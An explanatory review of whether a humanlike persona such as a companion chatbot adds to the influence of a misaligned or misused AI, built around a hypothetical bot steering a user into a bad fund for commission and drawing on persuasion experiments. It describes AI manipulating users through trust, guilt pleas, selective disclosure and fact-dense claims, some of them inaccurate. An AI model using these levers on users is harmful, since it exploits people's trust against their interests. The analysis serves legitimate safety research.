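# Do humanlike AI personas add to the influence of a misaligned or misused AI?

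## The claim and what would count as evidence for it

A humanlike persona is a consistent character that an AI system presents to its users. It may have a name, a personality, a voice or a face, and it may claim to have feelings or to be the user's friend. Companion apps such as Replika depend on a persona, and general-purpose assistants have a milder form. Some researchers, and at least one head of an AI company, think a persona gives an AI extra power over its users, which would be dangerous if the system or its operator were working against them. A sceptic can reply that a persona adds little to the influence any fluent, well-informed chatbot already has.

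Take a woman who asks an AI whether to move her savings into a certain fund. The fund is a bad one, and the company that runs the AI earns a commission on every sale. Suppose first that she puts the question to a plain assistant, which gives her three reasons to buy. Now suppose that the same three reasons, word for word, come from a chatbot called Mia, which she has talked to most evenings for a year and regards as a friend. How much likelier is she to move the money in the second case? (For a fair comparison she would need to have used the plain assistant every evening for a year as well, because a long memory of her affairs could help to persuade her whatever character came with it.)

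### Terms

An anthropomorphic cue is a single design feature that leads people to see a system as humanlike. In a typical example from *Exploring the Effects of Chatbot Anthropomorphism and Human Empathy* (2025), some participants met a chatbot called "AI-Bot-002" with a robot as its profile picture, and others met "Jamie", with a cartoon silhouette of a person. Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues (2024) list many more cues in *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, including the word "I", a realistic voice, invented childhood memories and lines such as "You're my best friend".

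Humanlike cues differ in strength. *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception* (2026) compared eight designs of a chatbot that supports decisions. A humanlike way of writing had the largest effect on how human the agent seemed, a photo of a person had a smaller, borderline effect, and a human name alone had none. The design accounted for under 2% of the variation in how humanlike people found the agent, so an experiment that changes only a name is a weak test of a persona. A full persona also combines cues and sustains them over time, whereas most field studies examine particular cues or people's immediate responses, as *AI Persona, Service Consumption, and User Intent Entropy* (2026) points out.

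Developers design human-likeness and users perceive it, but either can occur without the other. *Disambiguating Anthropomorphism and Anthropomimesis in Human-Robot Interaction* (2026) uses "anthropomorphism" for what users perceive and "anthropomimesis" for what developers put in. The worry about influence applies only when developers choose a humanlike design and that design works on users.

Conversational fluency is the ability to hold a relevant, coherent and well-informed dialogue, whatever character the system presents. The plain assistant in the savings example has it too. Rapport is a sense of mutual liking and understanding within a conversation. Attachment is a lasting bond that shows in reliance, distress at separation and the wish to return. Mia might create rapport in one evening, but attachment presumably takes much longer, and a twenty-minute experiment can hardly test for it.

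A misaligned AI pursues goals that its developers and users did not intend. A misused AI serves an operator or a third party against the interests of the people it talks to. The savings example is a case of misuse because of the commission. If training had left the AI with an unintended goal that the sale happened to serve, the example would be a case of misalignment, though the woman would notice no difference.

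"Influence" covers both fair and unfair means. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes manipulation, which works without a person's full awareness or understanding, from rational persuasion by honest argument, but notes that researchers disagree about how to tell them apart in practice. Mia's three reasons might each be true, but influence on people is measured by how much their beliefs or behavior change.

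### The argument and the reply to it

Laid out in steps, the argument that a persona amplifies hostile influence goes like this:

1. Humanlike design leads people to feel rapport with an AI and to trust it.
2. People who feel rapport and trust are more open to the AI's influence.
3. This openness does not depend on whose goals the influence serves.
4. So humanlike design also adds influence when the AI or its operator has goals hostile to the user.

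Gabriel and colleagues come close to this form. They think trust and emotional attachment are the two mechanisms most likely to enable harm, and they expect that a user might endorse a beloved companion's views or hand over decisions to a trusted assistant. That gives the AI, and through it the company behind it, considerable influence, which a manipulative actor could exploit. Erickson (2026), in *The Fake Friend Dilemma*, describes users who trust an agent that appears supportive while it pursues goals at odds with theirs, with harms including covert advertising and political propaganda.

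Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, makes a political version of the claim in *The Adolescence of Technology*. He takes "AI girlfriends" as one sign that present models can already have a powerful psychological influence. He fears that an unscrupulous leader could use much stronger versions to secure loyalty, and that AI companies could do something similar to their own customers. His most alarming case is an agent that learns about a person over years and uses that knowledge to influence them. But much of the agent's power would come from the knowledge, which a plain assistant with the same memory would also have.

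Making a chatbot seem more like a person may not make people trust it more or see it as a better source of advice. In an experiment with about 2,400 people, *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (2025) found that users saw the most humanlike version of a chatbot as more humanlike than the least humanlike version, but not as detectably more intelligent or competent. The effect on perceived human-likeness was detectable in Brazil, Germany and the United States, but not in Egypt, India or Japan.

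Liking also doesn't always lead to influence. People have friends they would never ask for advice about money. Rapport may do more to keep someone talking, or to draw out private information, than to change a belief, and these are separate effects.

For AI safety, the most important premise is that a user's openness does not depend on whose goals it serves. This is plausible as long as the user cannot see the goals, but hostile goals tend to leave traces, such as losses or odd requests. An attached user might explain these away for longer than a stranger would, which would make the persona more useful to a hostile system than to a benign one. Or the user might feel betrayed and leave. Gabriel and colleagues mention betrayal as a reaction when a companion's output breaks the expectations that users have of a friend, but they have erratic output in mind rather than a hidden agenda.

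The sceptic can accept all three premises, because the argument would be sound even if Mia added only a hundredth of a point to what the plain assistant achieves. The sceptic's claim is that the persona adds little and conversational fluency produces nearly all of the influence. Research on what makes chatbots persuasive lends this some support. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) summarises large experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues (2025), in which persuasion depended mainly on how rich in facts the replies were, rather than on personalisation or the scale of the model. In *Just the Facts* (2026), which concerns dialogues about conspiracy beliefs, researchers asked 584 persuaded participants what had moved them. Most credited tailored facts, evidence and logic, and far fewer mentioned the AI's trustworthiness or expertise.

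Neither result measures what a persona adds. People are bad at identifying what changed their minds, and the woman with the savings would very likely cite Mia's three reasons too. In the same study, participants who stayed unpersuaded did complain that the AI wasn't trustworthy or objective, and the size of the effect depended somewhat on trust in AI. Facts are also unusually likely to persuade people in a dispute over a conspiracy theory, whereas a chatbot that asks its user to keep a secret has little evidence to present.

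### Which evidence bears on which premise

No single kind of study tests the whole argument.

| Evidence | What it can test | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Studies of plain-text chatbots | How much influence fluency has without a marked persona | Whether a persona would add to it |
| Experiments that vary cues within one conversation | Whether design produces rapport and trust, and whether people then shift more | Attachment, and usually hostile goals |
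| Trials over several weeks | Whether attachment forms, and whether it changes how people respond | Hostile goals, unless the trial includes them |
| Experiments and field cases with a hidden aim | Whether influence survives when the goals are hostile | The persona's part in it, unless a plain system has the same aim |
| Robot studies | Whether people trust and obey a machine with a body | Whether the results carry over to text and voice |
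| Case reports, and observed behaviour of devoted users | Whether strong influence on particular people can occur at all | How often it occurs, and what a plain system would have done |
| Accounts of AI takeover | Where extra influence would matter most | Whether the influence exists |

Case reports are the most vivid of these and the hardest to use. If a man harms himself after months of talking with a companion chatbot, the transcript may prove that the chatbot encouraged him, but not what would have happened if a nameless assistant had produced the same sentences. We can learn that only by comparing the chatbot with a version without the persona, which requires a way to measure influence.

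### Measuring the added effect

Let E(plain) be the average change that a plain system brings about in some outcome, measured against people who had no such conversation, and let E(persona) be the average change from the same system, saying the same things, with a persona. The added effect is the difference

A = E(persona) − E(plain),

and the ratio is

R = E(persona) / E(plain).

Suppose that on a scale from 0 to 100 the version with a persona shifts people by 11 points and the plain version by 10. Then the difference, A, is 1 and the ratio, R, is 1.1, so the persona adds a tenth of what the plain system achieves. If the shifts were 2 and 1, A would still be 1, but R would be 2, and the persona would account for half of the total. The claim that a persona adds little compared with fluency means that R is close to 1, so a positive A does not refute it. How much harm the persona itself does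 depends on A and on how many people the system talks to. R becomes useless when the plain system has almost no effect, because dividing by a number near zero can produce a ratio of any size.

Small differences take many participants to detect. If individual changes have a standard deviation of 20 points, for example, an experiment needs about 63 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point effect at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting a 1-point difference between the persona and plain conditions would take about 6,300 in each group, because the required number grows with the inverse square of the effect. An experiment with a few hundred participants that finds "no significant effect" of a persona therefore rules out little more than a large A.

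A could be zero or negative. The closest published match to the savings example may be an experiment in *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026). In it, 407 people read about a fictional city that planned a flood barrier and had been advised by experts to set aside a risk budget. Participants decided whether to approve the budget, then talked to an assistant that argued against the experts. The counterarguments were the same for everyone, but the assistant's tone was neutral for some participants and warm for others. The warm assistant used emojis and greetings that praised the question. Some assistants also framed their explanations in terms of the participant's job, studies or hobbies.

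The neutral assistant without any tailoring was the most persuasive. Warmth alone lowered persuasion, so A for that cue was negative. Combining warmth with tailoring brought persuasion back to the neutral version's level, but not above it. Yazan and colleagues measured persuasion by changes in confidence in the experts, and reliance by changed decisions. They detected no difference in reliance between the groups, but with roughly a hundred people per group, that is weak evidence of no difference. Still, in every group, most of those who had first approved the budget turned against it after one conversation, as the sceptic would predict. However, the warm assistant was very different from Mia. It used a stock greeting and some emojis, and no participant had built a friendship with it over a year of evenings.

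### The baseline already has some persona

The formula for A assumes a plain system, but no such system quite exists. Even an ordinary chatbot says "I", is polite and sympathises. Natural language is itself an anthropomorphic cue, as Gabriel and colleagues observe, so an experimenter cannot remove every humanlike cue while keeping the conversation.

Ibrahim, Akbulut and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models*, measured how humanlike ordinary AI assistants are. They ran 960 simulated conversations with each of four assistants from 2024 (Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Mistral Large) and counted 14 humanlike behaviours. Two of these, first-person pronouns and validation of the user's feelings or views, each appeared in more than half of every assistant's messages. The opening questions invited such behaviour, so the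 rates are probably lower in routine office work. The researchers then had 1,101 people talk to one of two versions of Gemini, prompted to be either very humanlike or as little humanlike as possible. On a five-point scale of human-likeness, the first version averaged 4 and the second still averaged 3.25.

Experiments of this sort compare more persona with less. They measure the effect of the last increase in human-likeness, from 3.25 to 4, but not the effect of the increase below it. If influence grows mainly by degrees with human-likeness, the measured A understates the total effect. If most of the influence appears as soon as a machine answers in good sentences, A misses nearly all of it, although it is then hard to say whether the missing part comes from the persona or from fluency. This matters less for a developer than it might seem, because the human-likeness a developer could remove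 without ruining a product is roughly what an experimenter can vary.

The plain version may also become more humanlike as a conversation goes on. Ibrahim and colleagues found that, for nine of the 14 humanlike behaviours, at least half of the first appearances came after the opening exchange, and that one humanlike reply made another more likely in the next turn. In a long trial, the two versions could become more alike unless someone keeps checking the transcripts.

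Experimenters can also err in the other direction. *CompanionSim* (2026), a set of simulated conversations for studying companionship behaviour in chatbots, leaves out "listening and observing" because typical chatbots do it anyway. It does include versions that act less like companions, one that reminds the user they are talking to an AI and one that deliberately invalidates what the user says. Using the invalidating version as a baseline would overstate the friendly persona's effect, because a chatbot that dismisses people's feelings has an unpleasant persona rather than none.

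### What an average can hide

E(persona) and E(plain) are averages, so an A of one point could mean that everyone moved by one point, or that one person in fifty moved by fifty points and the rest did not move at all. The two outcomes are about equally useful to a firm selling investment funds, but the second is more useful to a system that needs a few devoted helpers.

Gabriel and colleagues cite research that gives some reason to expect the uneven pattern. People whom experimenters had made more aware of their loneliness saw robots as more humanlike, and persistently lonely people were likely to form humanlike attachments to virtual companions. A study that gives a general sample ten minutes with an unfamiliar chatbot will include few people in the position of the woman who talks to Mia every evening, so its average result will mostly reflect the effect on everyone else.

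## Which channels of influence a humanlike persona could add to

If the woman with the savings is more likely to move her money for Mia than for a plain assistant, there are at least eight possible reasons. She might give Mia's arguments more weight, think Mia more competent, trust Mia's intentions, tell Mia more about herself, talk to Mia more often, feel that she owes Mia something, feel loyal to Mia, or treat Mia as an authority. Some of these effects need a character and others need only good writing, so an experiment that removes the character should eliminate only the first kind.

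### Theories of social response

In the 1990s Clifford Nass, Byron Reeves and their colleagues argued that people treat computers as social beings without meaning to. *All Too Human?* (Akbulut, Weidinger and colleagues, 2024) describes experiments from 1994 in which participants were polite to computers, applied gender stereotypes to them and saw them as agents, although they knew they were dealing with machines. If computers that could hardly hold a conversation set off these social habits, a plain chatbot presumably sets off most of them already, and the name and feelings of a persona like Mia would add little. Later researchers revised the theory to say that people adjust how socially they behave to the humanlike cues a machine gives, so each further cue could add something. An experiment with several levels of human-likeness could test which version is right, because influence should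 stay flat across the levels under the original theory and rise under the revised one.

Conversation itself may be the strongest cue for people to see an AI as humanlike. According to *Large language models for promoting physical activity*, a review of health research, chatbots built on language models seem to prompt this perception far more than any earlier conversational technology did. That would support the sceptical view that a humanlike persona adds little to an AI's influence.

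*Understanding Persuasive Interactions between Generative Social Agents and Humans* (Vonschallen, Schmiedel and Eyssel, 2026) summarises several competing theories of persuasion, including the Elaboration Likelihood Model from the 1980s. In this model, people who are motivated and able to think carefully about the arguments do so, which is called the central route. Otherwise they take the peripheral route and go by surface cues, such as how attractive the speaker is or how many arguments there are, and any change of mind tends to be less durable. A persona is mostly a peripheral cue, so it should add most influence when people don't care about the topic or can't judge it, and that influence should fade sooner than the effect of the arguments. The woman cares about her savings but may know too little about funds to check Mia's reasons, so the persona could still sway her. The fading may not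 protect her either, because Mia renews the cue every evening.

Some psychologists doubt that there are two routes. In a rival account, the Unimodel, people weigh arguments and cues together as evidence in a single process. This fits long acquaintance with a persona fairly well, since "Mia has been right before" is a reason to trust her as well as a feeling. If the Unimodel is correct, a persona could also sway people who are thinking hard.

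A parasocial bond is a one-sided attachment to a media figure, such as a television presenter who doesn't know the viewer exists. A chatbot does answer, but the bond is still one-sided. *Tool or Companion?* describes a user who confides in a system that responds without reciprocity, vulnerability or accountability. Muldoon and Parke (2025) likewise argue in *Cruel companionship* that companion apps promise intimacy while ruling out a mutual relationship. The persona's role is clearest in this theory because a parasocial bond requires somebody to be attached to.

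### Facts, argument and perceived competence

An AI needs only fluency to influence people through facts and arguments. If Mia and the plain assistant give the same three reasons, the reasons are equally good, so for this channel, varying the arguments in an experiment should produce large differences and varying only the persona should produce none. Researchers usually measure this channel by information density, the number of checkable claims an AI makes. A hostile system can use it without lying. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that selective disclosure can change a decision even when every disclosed fact is true. For example, the assistant could give three true reasons to buy the fund and leave out the fees.

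A persona might still change how much weight people give the arguments. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) maps the psychological mechanisms through which AI could persuade people harmfully, starting with "trust and rapport". It treats rapport as a basis for honest persuasion as well as manipulation, since people may be more receptive to a sound argument from someone they trust. If a persona works by making people listen, it should help good arguments more than bad ones, but if it substitutes for argument, it should help bad ones at least as much. An experimenter could test which is true by giving four groups either strong or weak reasons in either a plain or a humanlike voice.

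Perceived competence also seems to come mostly from fluency. Gabriel and colleagues define "competence trust" as a user's belief that an assistant has the skills to do what it is supposed to do. They note that chatbots tend to produce believable text even when it is false or nonsensical, and that too much competence trust is especially risky where users lack expertise, such as in managing their finances. *Are You Sure?* (2026), a study of how people overlook risks from AI agents, distinguishes two causes of trust that usually occur together. Fluent, confident behaviour makes a system seem credible, while a conversational style leads people to see it as humanlike and apply social rules of trust to it.

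Some evidence suggests that a humanlike form adds to perceived competence. Akbulut and colleagues cite research in which people attributed more intelligence to robots that looked human than to mechanical-looking ones. In *Engagement With Conversational Agent–Enabled Interventions in Cardiometabolic Disease Self-Management*, a review of health chatbots, one user of a human character called Laura doubted that a dog or a cat would have had the same credibility. But a talking dog is also a persona, and one poorly suited to giving medical advice, so this comment doesn't compare a humanlike persona with no persona. The experiment described earlier, with about 2,400 people, detected no gain in perceived competence.

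If fluent language influences people by making a chatbot seem competent, then confident wording should make them rely on it more, and a name or a friendly greeting should not. Any advantage from the persona might also shrink with use. Gabriel and colleagues report that trust in virtual agents has tended to start high and fall as people learn what the systems can do, and that a humanlike appearance can raise expectations that the system then fails to meet. Most of this research predates current models, which disappoint people less often.

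### Trust in the speaker's intentions

In the savings example, the woman has to believe that the adviser is on her side as well as competent, because a brilliant adviser who is secretly paid by the fund is worse for her than a mediocre one. Gabriel and colleagues call this belief "alignment trust", the belief that an assistant or its developers have the right motives and commitments towards the user. On their account, humanlike features create liking and familiarity, and people who like an assistant come to assume that it shares their interests. Users who think the assistant can love them are most prone to this, but people also bond with systems they know to be machines. In their example, a user regards her assistant as a trusted friend that books holidays to suit her, but its developer has designed it to favour airlines and hotels that paid for access.

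Alignment trust can come from an AI's role as well as from its friendliness. Gabriel and colleagues also describe a user who asks an AI for medical advice and expects it to be committed to her health, as a doctor would be. A plain assistant labeled "your financial adviser" might gain the same trust without having a name or expressing feelings.

People may not check the motives of a useful machine at all. *The AI Cognitive Trojan Horse* (2026) proposes that making AI useful may give it characteristics that bypass the mental defences people evolved for judging what others tell them, even when the AI is accurate and isn't deliberately deceptive. This is only a hypothesis, but if it is right, the plain assistant bypasses those defences too, and Mia's friendship adds less to the AI's influence.

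An experiment could test alignment trust by telling half of the participants about the commission. If the persona's advantage depends on people assuming it has good intentions, learning of the commission should remove much of that advantage, unless people feel close enough to Mia to excuse it. Asking people how much they trust a system is less informative. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025) reports a seven-day experiment on romance scams, in which participants felt more emotional trust in a partner run by a language model than in a human partner, and were more willing to try an app it recommended. However, both partners were trying to build a bond, so the experiment can't show how a plain assistant would have done with the same request.

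### Disclosure and return visits

A persona could also work indirectly, by giving the system more information about a person or more chances to talk to them.

Akbulut and colleagues describe users who come to feel close to a humanlike system and then reveal things they would tell only a close friend, partner or relative. Users reveal more when the system's replies seem empathetic or share something personal in return. *Privacy and Human-AI Relationships* cites a study of Replika users in which seeing the chatbot as humanlike and authentic encouraged this kind of exchange. *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* (Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues, 2026) provides experimental evidence for part of the mechanism. In it, 492 university students spent 15 minutes online swapping answers to personal questions with a partner, whose answers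 came either from real people or from a language model that had invented six students. When the questions were emotional and participants believed their partner was human, they felt closer to the invented students than to the real ones, apparently because the invented students revealed more about themselves.

A humanlike persona can share details of an invented life, which a plain assistant doesn't have, so it might draw out more from users about subjects like loneliness. But users might tell a plain assistant more about embarrassing subjects, such as debts or a rash. Akbulut and colleagues point out that humanlike robots in healthcare may make patients feel ashamed, and ashamed patients hold back important information.

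What people disclose adds to a system's influence only if the system uses it. El-Sayed and colleagues give the example of a person prone to anxiety, who may be easier to manipulate through fearmongering. An experiment would therefore need to test first whether the persona gets people to disclose more, and then whether the extra information makes later messages more persuasive. The extra information could easily fail to do so, since personalisation mattered little compared with facts in the large experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues.

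The best-known academic warning about humanlike chatbots centers on users' willingness to reveal personal information. Peter, Riemer and West (2025), in *The benefits and dangers of anthropomorphic conversational agents*, review evidence that language models match or outdo people at writing persuasively and empathetically, inferring a user's traits from text and imitating human conversation. In a shorter article for general readers, *Evidence shows AI systems are already too much like humans* (2025), they call the effect of these abilities "anthropomorphic seduction". They argue that chatbots allow manipulation on a large scale because they are highly persuasive and users trust them enough to reveal very personal things. They ask what could sell a product better than a trusted companion who mentions it in passing, which is exactly Mia's situation. However, most of the abilities they list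 come from fluency with language, so their argument supports a warning about chatbots in general more than one about personas.

Return visits could matter even if the persona adds nothing to any single conversation. Suppose each conversation shifts the woman's view of the fund by half a point, whichever assistant she talks to, and the shifts add up. If she talks to the plain assistant 12 times in a season and to Mia 30 times, the totals are

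12 × 0.5 = 6 points and 30 × 0.5 = 15 points.

Within a conversation, A is 0 and R is 1, but over the season A is 9 and R is 2.5. Real shifts probably don't simply add up, because people tire of hearing the same case, so the gap would be smaller. A trial that assigns everyone the same number of conversations excludes this channel, as does the fair comparison at the start of the savings example. To measure it, researchers have to let people choose whether to come back.

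Some evidence suggests that people would return more often to a humanlike chatbot. The review of health chatbots found that humanlike features could make patients more invested in a programme, and that patients often complained of agents that were "not human enough". Chatbots also invite people back. In transcripts of people seeking emotional support, *Generative Confidants* (2026) found frequent reminders that the AI was available and present, as well as claims that it had feelings. But people return to search engines every day without such encouragement, so usefulness could account for a large share of visits to chatbots.

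### Obligation and loyalty

People tend to return favours, and the psychologist Robert Cialdini counts this reciprocity among the main principles of influence. B. J. Fogg, who studied persuasive technology, argued that computers could also use reciprocity, along with praise and apparent similarity. This channel depends heavily on a persona, because people find it hard to feel indebted to a tool like a search box. But people were polite to the computers of 1994, which suggests that they could feel a weak sense of obligation to a computer without a persona.

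A humanlike persona could also influence users through guilt. Akbulut and colleagues warn that users who believe a companion's stated feelings are real may feel responsible for its well-being, feel remorse when they can't meet its needs and feel compelled to keep checking on it. One of the humanlike features they list is the line "I feel lonely when you're not around". El-Sayed and colleagues add that guilt makes people readier to agree, whereas anger sometimes leads them to argue back. This suggests that pleading would work better for an AI than threatening.

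An experimenter could have a humanlike persona and a plain assistant each ask the user for something that takes effort and benefits only the AI. The persona should get far more compliance, and the plain assistant might get almost none. But both systems are supposed to say the same things, and "I'd be hurt if you sold the fund" means something different coming from an assistant that has never claimed to feel anything. Removing the plea from both versions would leave this channel untested, while keeping it in both would make the plain assistant more humanlike. The experimenter has to decide whether a plea is part of the message or part of the persona, and two careful studies could get very different answers just because they decided differently.

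Loyalty lasts longer than a sense of debt. A loyal user stays with one AI even when an equally good one is available, defends it against critics and perhaps acts on its behalf. Akbulut and colleagues cite a study of voice assistants in which users who felt familiarity and affinity with their assistant were reluctant to swap it for an equally capable substitute. The assistant's competence can't explain their reluctance, but habit might.

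An experimenter could test loyalty by having some participants use an AI with a humanlike persona for several weeks while others use a plain assistant for just as long. The experimenter could then offer each participant a replacement with the same abilities and memory of past conversations but a different name and manner, and those who refuse want the character itself. Next, the experimenter could show all participants evidence that the original AI had misled them and measure how much they need before they stop taking its advice. If attachment produces loyalty, people with the persona should need more evidence than people with the plain assistant.

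### Authority

Authority is a separate channel from friendship. People often follow experts because they use the mental shortcut that experts can be trusted, without needing to like them or follow their reasoning. A doctor or professor persona can carry authority, but so can a job title alone. El-Sayed and colleagues list false authority and fake expertise under deception rather than anthropomorphism, although they count role names such as "tutor" among the cues that make a chatbot seem human.

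Warmth and authority also overlap in moral advice. *Large language model attributes and perceived moral agency of artificial moral advisors* describes displays of confidence and emotion as shortcuts that lead people to see a language model as more humanlike, especially when it gives moral guidance. In other settings, warmth may reduce authority. That could explain why the neutral assistant was more persuasive in the flood-barrier experiment by Yazan and colleagues, though they did not set out to test that explanation. A cleaner test would give half of the assistants an expert title and half of each group a friendly manner. If authority has its own effect, the title should raise compliance whether or not the assistant is friendly. A robot's authority may also depend on its body, which a chatbot doesn't have.

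### Reasons a persona might add little or backfire

People may discount friendliness from a machine. In *When Workout Buddies Are Virtual* (2026), a study of exercise with AI and human partners, one participant said of the friendly agent that "it was just an AI trying to motivate me". This roughly fits the Persuasion Knowledge Model, which Vonschallen and colleagues also describe. According to the model, people know something about how persuaders operate and use that knowledge to cope with them. Once the woman sees Mia's kindness as a sales technique, it should stop working.

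Believing that a partner is an AI seems to weaken closeness without preventing it. In the study by Kleinert and colleagues, participants who thought they were exchanging answers with an AI wrote less and felt less close than those who thought their partner was human, but their closeness still grew. The prepared answers were the same under either label, so the label itself must have caused the drop. In the exercise study, too, other participants described a supportive alliance with the agent, especially when it responded with empathy to their struggles.

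Too much human-likeness may repel people. Many feel uneasy at a robot that looks almost human but not quite, an effect called the "uncanny valley", and *AI Chatbot Anthropomorphism and Consumer Decision-Making* extends the worry to chatbots. If chatbots do have this effect, their influence should rise with human-likeness up to a point and then fall. An experiment that compared only two versions could then find a gain, a loss or no difference, depending on how human-like each version was. However, the best evidence for the uncanny valley concerns appearance. Gabriel and colleagues report that behaviour meant to create closeness, such as a personal reaction to what someone has said, is associated with greater emotional trust in every kind of AI that researchers have examined, and that it can make up for low reliability. Mia has no face, so the uncanny valley is probably a weaker protection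 against her than against a robot.

Human-likeness could also make people warier of an AI's motives. The essay *Anthropomorphizing AI might be good, actually* notes that humans share many of the properties that make advanced AI worrying: they are competent, pursue goals, behave unpredictably and deceive. People have far more experience of being lied to by other people than by machines, so an AI that seems like a person might prompt the right kind of suspicion. The author holds this view only weakly. A commenter objected that some people have already fallen in love with their chatbots and so might not see the danger. The author agreed that some people would miss it, while others would notice it.

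The essay is about public opinion, and the woman could fear AI in general while trusting Mia. But its argument does point to an advantage of the plain assistant for anyone who wants to misuse it. Gabriel and colleagues describe a distinction some philosophers draw: relying on a thing means predicting from its past behaviour, while trusting someone involves a view of their motives. A person who merely relies on an assistant may never consider its motives. To find out which effect is larger, an experimenter could give both versions the same hidden commission, leave the same clues to it in their replies and count how many people in each group notice. More of Mia's users should notice if human-likeness makes people suspicious, and fewer if attachment to her makes them less watchful.

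## How persuasive plain-text chatbots are

Judging how much a persona like Mia adds requires an estimate of E(plain), the plain system's average effect. If that effect is very small, even a slight addition from the persona would be a large relative increase. Researchers have measured E(plain) best for political opinions, by having a chatbot argue for a policy and asking people before and afterwards how much they agree with it.

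Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (*Science*, December 2025), ran what they believe is the largest test of chatbot persuasion. In three experiments, 76,977 adults in the UK talked with one of 19 language models, in conversations covering 707 political issues. Each person rated their agreement with some statements from 0 to 100, exchanged 2 to 10 rounds of messages with a model instructed to persuade them towards one side, and rated the statements again. The control group had no persuasive conversation, and the effect is the difference between the two groups' average final ratings.

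The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. Their average effect across all the conditions tested was 9.4 percentage points, or 15.2 among people who had started out opposed. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) puts the realistic effect of political advertising on vote choices at less than one point. The two figures aren't quite comparable, because votes are probably harder to shift than survey ratings. Still, a persona would have to add about nine more points to have as large an effect as the plain conversation.

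### What made some models more persuasive

Hackenburg and colleagues varied the model, its training, its strategy and what it knew about the participant. They did not set out to vary the model's character, so we can't estimate A, the added effect of a persona, from their results. The results do show what kinds of things persuade people in a text conversation. All figures in the table are percentage points.

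| What the researchers changed | Effect without the change | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times more computing power in training (a projection beyond the largest models) | 10.6 | 1.6 |
| Sending the most promising of several draft replies, open models | 7.3 | 2.3 |
| The same, AI companies' own models | 9.8 | 0.6 |
| An instruction to use facts and evidence | 8.3 | 2.3 |
| Information about the participant | 8.5 | 0.4 |

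Bigger models were more persuasive, but differences in post-training, the stage that shapes a model's behaviour after it has learned from a mass of text, could matter more. Two versions of GPT-4o released seven months apart, and presumably the same size, differed in persuasiveness by 3.5 points, which is more than the researchers would expect from a hundredfold increase in computing power.

The researchers trained for persuasion directly by building a second model that predicted how much a reply would change someone's mind. The chatbot drafted at least 12 replies at every turn and sent the one with the best score. This made a small open model at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, so a malicious operator would not need access to the biggest systems. The scoring model could have favoured warm or flattering replies if those had worked best. The researchers observed about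 one more checkable claim per conversation, but they were counting claims, so warmth may have risen too.

Personalisation added little to the model's persuasiveness. The model received the participant's starting opinion and their reasons for it, and in some versions their age and politics as well. No method of personalisation gained more than one point, and the average gain corresponds to a ratio of about 1.05. This is only mildly reassuring about Amodei's agent that learns about a person over years, because such an agent would have far more information than a few survey answers.

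The researchers randomly gave each model one of eight persuasion prompts. The prompt that called for facts and evidence worked better than a bare instruction to be as persuasive as possible, and better than storytelling. Deep canvassing, a doorstep technique that relies on listening and exchanging experiences, did worse than the bare instruction. So did moral reframing, which recasts an issue in terms of the listener's own values. If rapport were the main source of persuasion in a short conversation, deep canvassing should have been one of the most effective strategies, though the models may simply have been bad at it.

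### Information density and its cost in accuracy

Hackenburg and colleagues attribute most of this pattern to information density, which they measured by counting checkable claims. Prompts that produced more claims were also more persuasive, and each extra claim was associated with a gain of about 0.3 points. Differences in density accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasion between the experimental conditions, and for 75% among the models that AI companies had trained themselves. At that rate per claim, a persona that added one point would have about the same effect as three more claims.

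The slope should be read with some caution because the researchers randomly assigned the prompts, not the number of claims. A prompt that calls for evidence may also make a chatbot sound more confident or write more, and either could persuade people. The correlation across the eight prompts was high (0.77), but its uncertainty interval ran from 0.09 to 0.99.

A fact-checking model, whose ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers, judged only 81% of all the claims accurate. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was instructed to use information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other prompts. The researchers also estimated that an operator who combined the best model, prompt, training and personalisation could move people by 15.9 points on average, and those who disagreed at the start by 26.1 points. With this combination, 30% of the claims were inaccurate.

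False claims don't seem to persuade better than true ones. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it became less accurate and no more persuasive. *How do AI models persuade?*, a summary by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which helped to run the study, suggests that a model may make false claims because it has to produce more and more claims and runs out of reliable ones. The plain assistant in the savings example could do the same with the fund. Without befriending the woman, it could give her a large number of reasons, some of them false, and she would have to check each one.

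### Experts against an AI slowed to human speed

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compares AI with talented or professional human persuaders. Its four experiments produced 18,978 conversations with 6,923 participants. The researchers did not tell participants whether a person or an AI was writing to them. The control group chatted with GPT-4o about a neutral topic. The first three experiments covered ten UK policies, and the researchers instructed the AI to supply information, the strategy that had worked best in the earlier study.

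Random members of the public moved their partners by 4.7 points, professional canvassers by 6.9, the best performers in a four-round online tournament by 7.2, and 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, by 8.3. The AI beat every group, by 4.6 to 8.2 points. The debaters chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours preparing and competed for prizes of up to £1,000, so lack of effort probably doesn't explain why the AI beat them.

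Speed is a better explanation for the AI's lead. A debater took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, whereas the AI produced 294 words almost at once. In the second experiment, the researchers tried to close this gap by bringing back 43 debaters for eight hours with a coaching tool. It showed them how far each of their earlier conversations had shifted the other person and what the AI would have written instead. The coached debaters made about 50% more claims. Their persuasiveness rose by one point, which could be chance, and the AI stayed 4.1 points ahead.

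The researchers also tested a handicapped version of the AI, which had to wait about a minute and a half before each reply and keep it to roughly 50 words, as a debater would. It made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and was about as persuasive as the coached debaters, with a measured difference of 0.0 points (95% interval −1.7 to 1.6).

Participants afterwards rated the slowed-down AI 7.5 points out of 100 more humanlike than the fast one, but it was 4.2 points less persuasive. This is the experiment's closest test of human-likeness, but the slower AI was also less informative. People felt less understood by it and enjoyed it less, too. Any benefit from seeming human was too small to make up for the loss of about 25 claims. An experiment that slowed the AI down but let it keep all its claims would be a better test.

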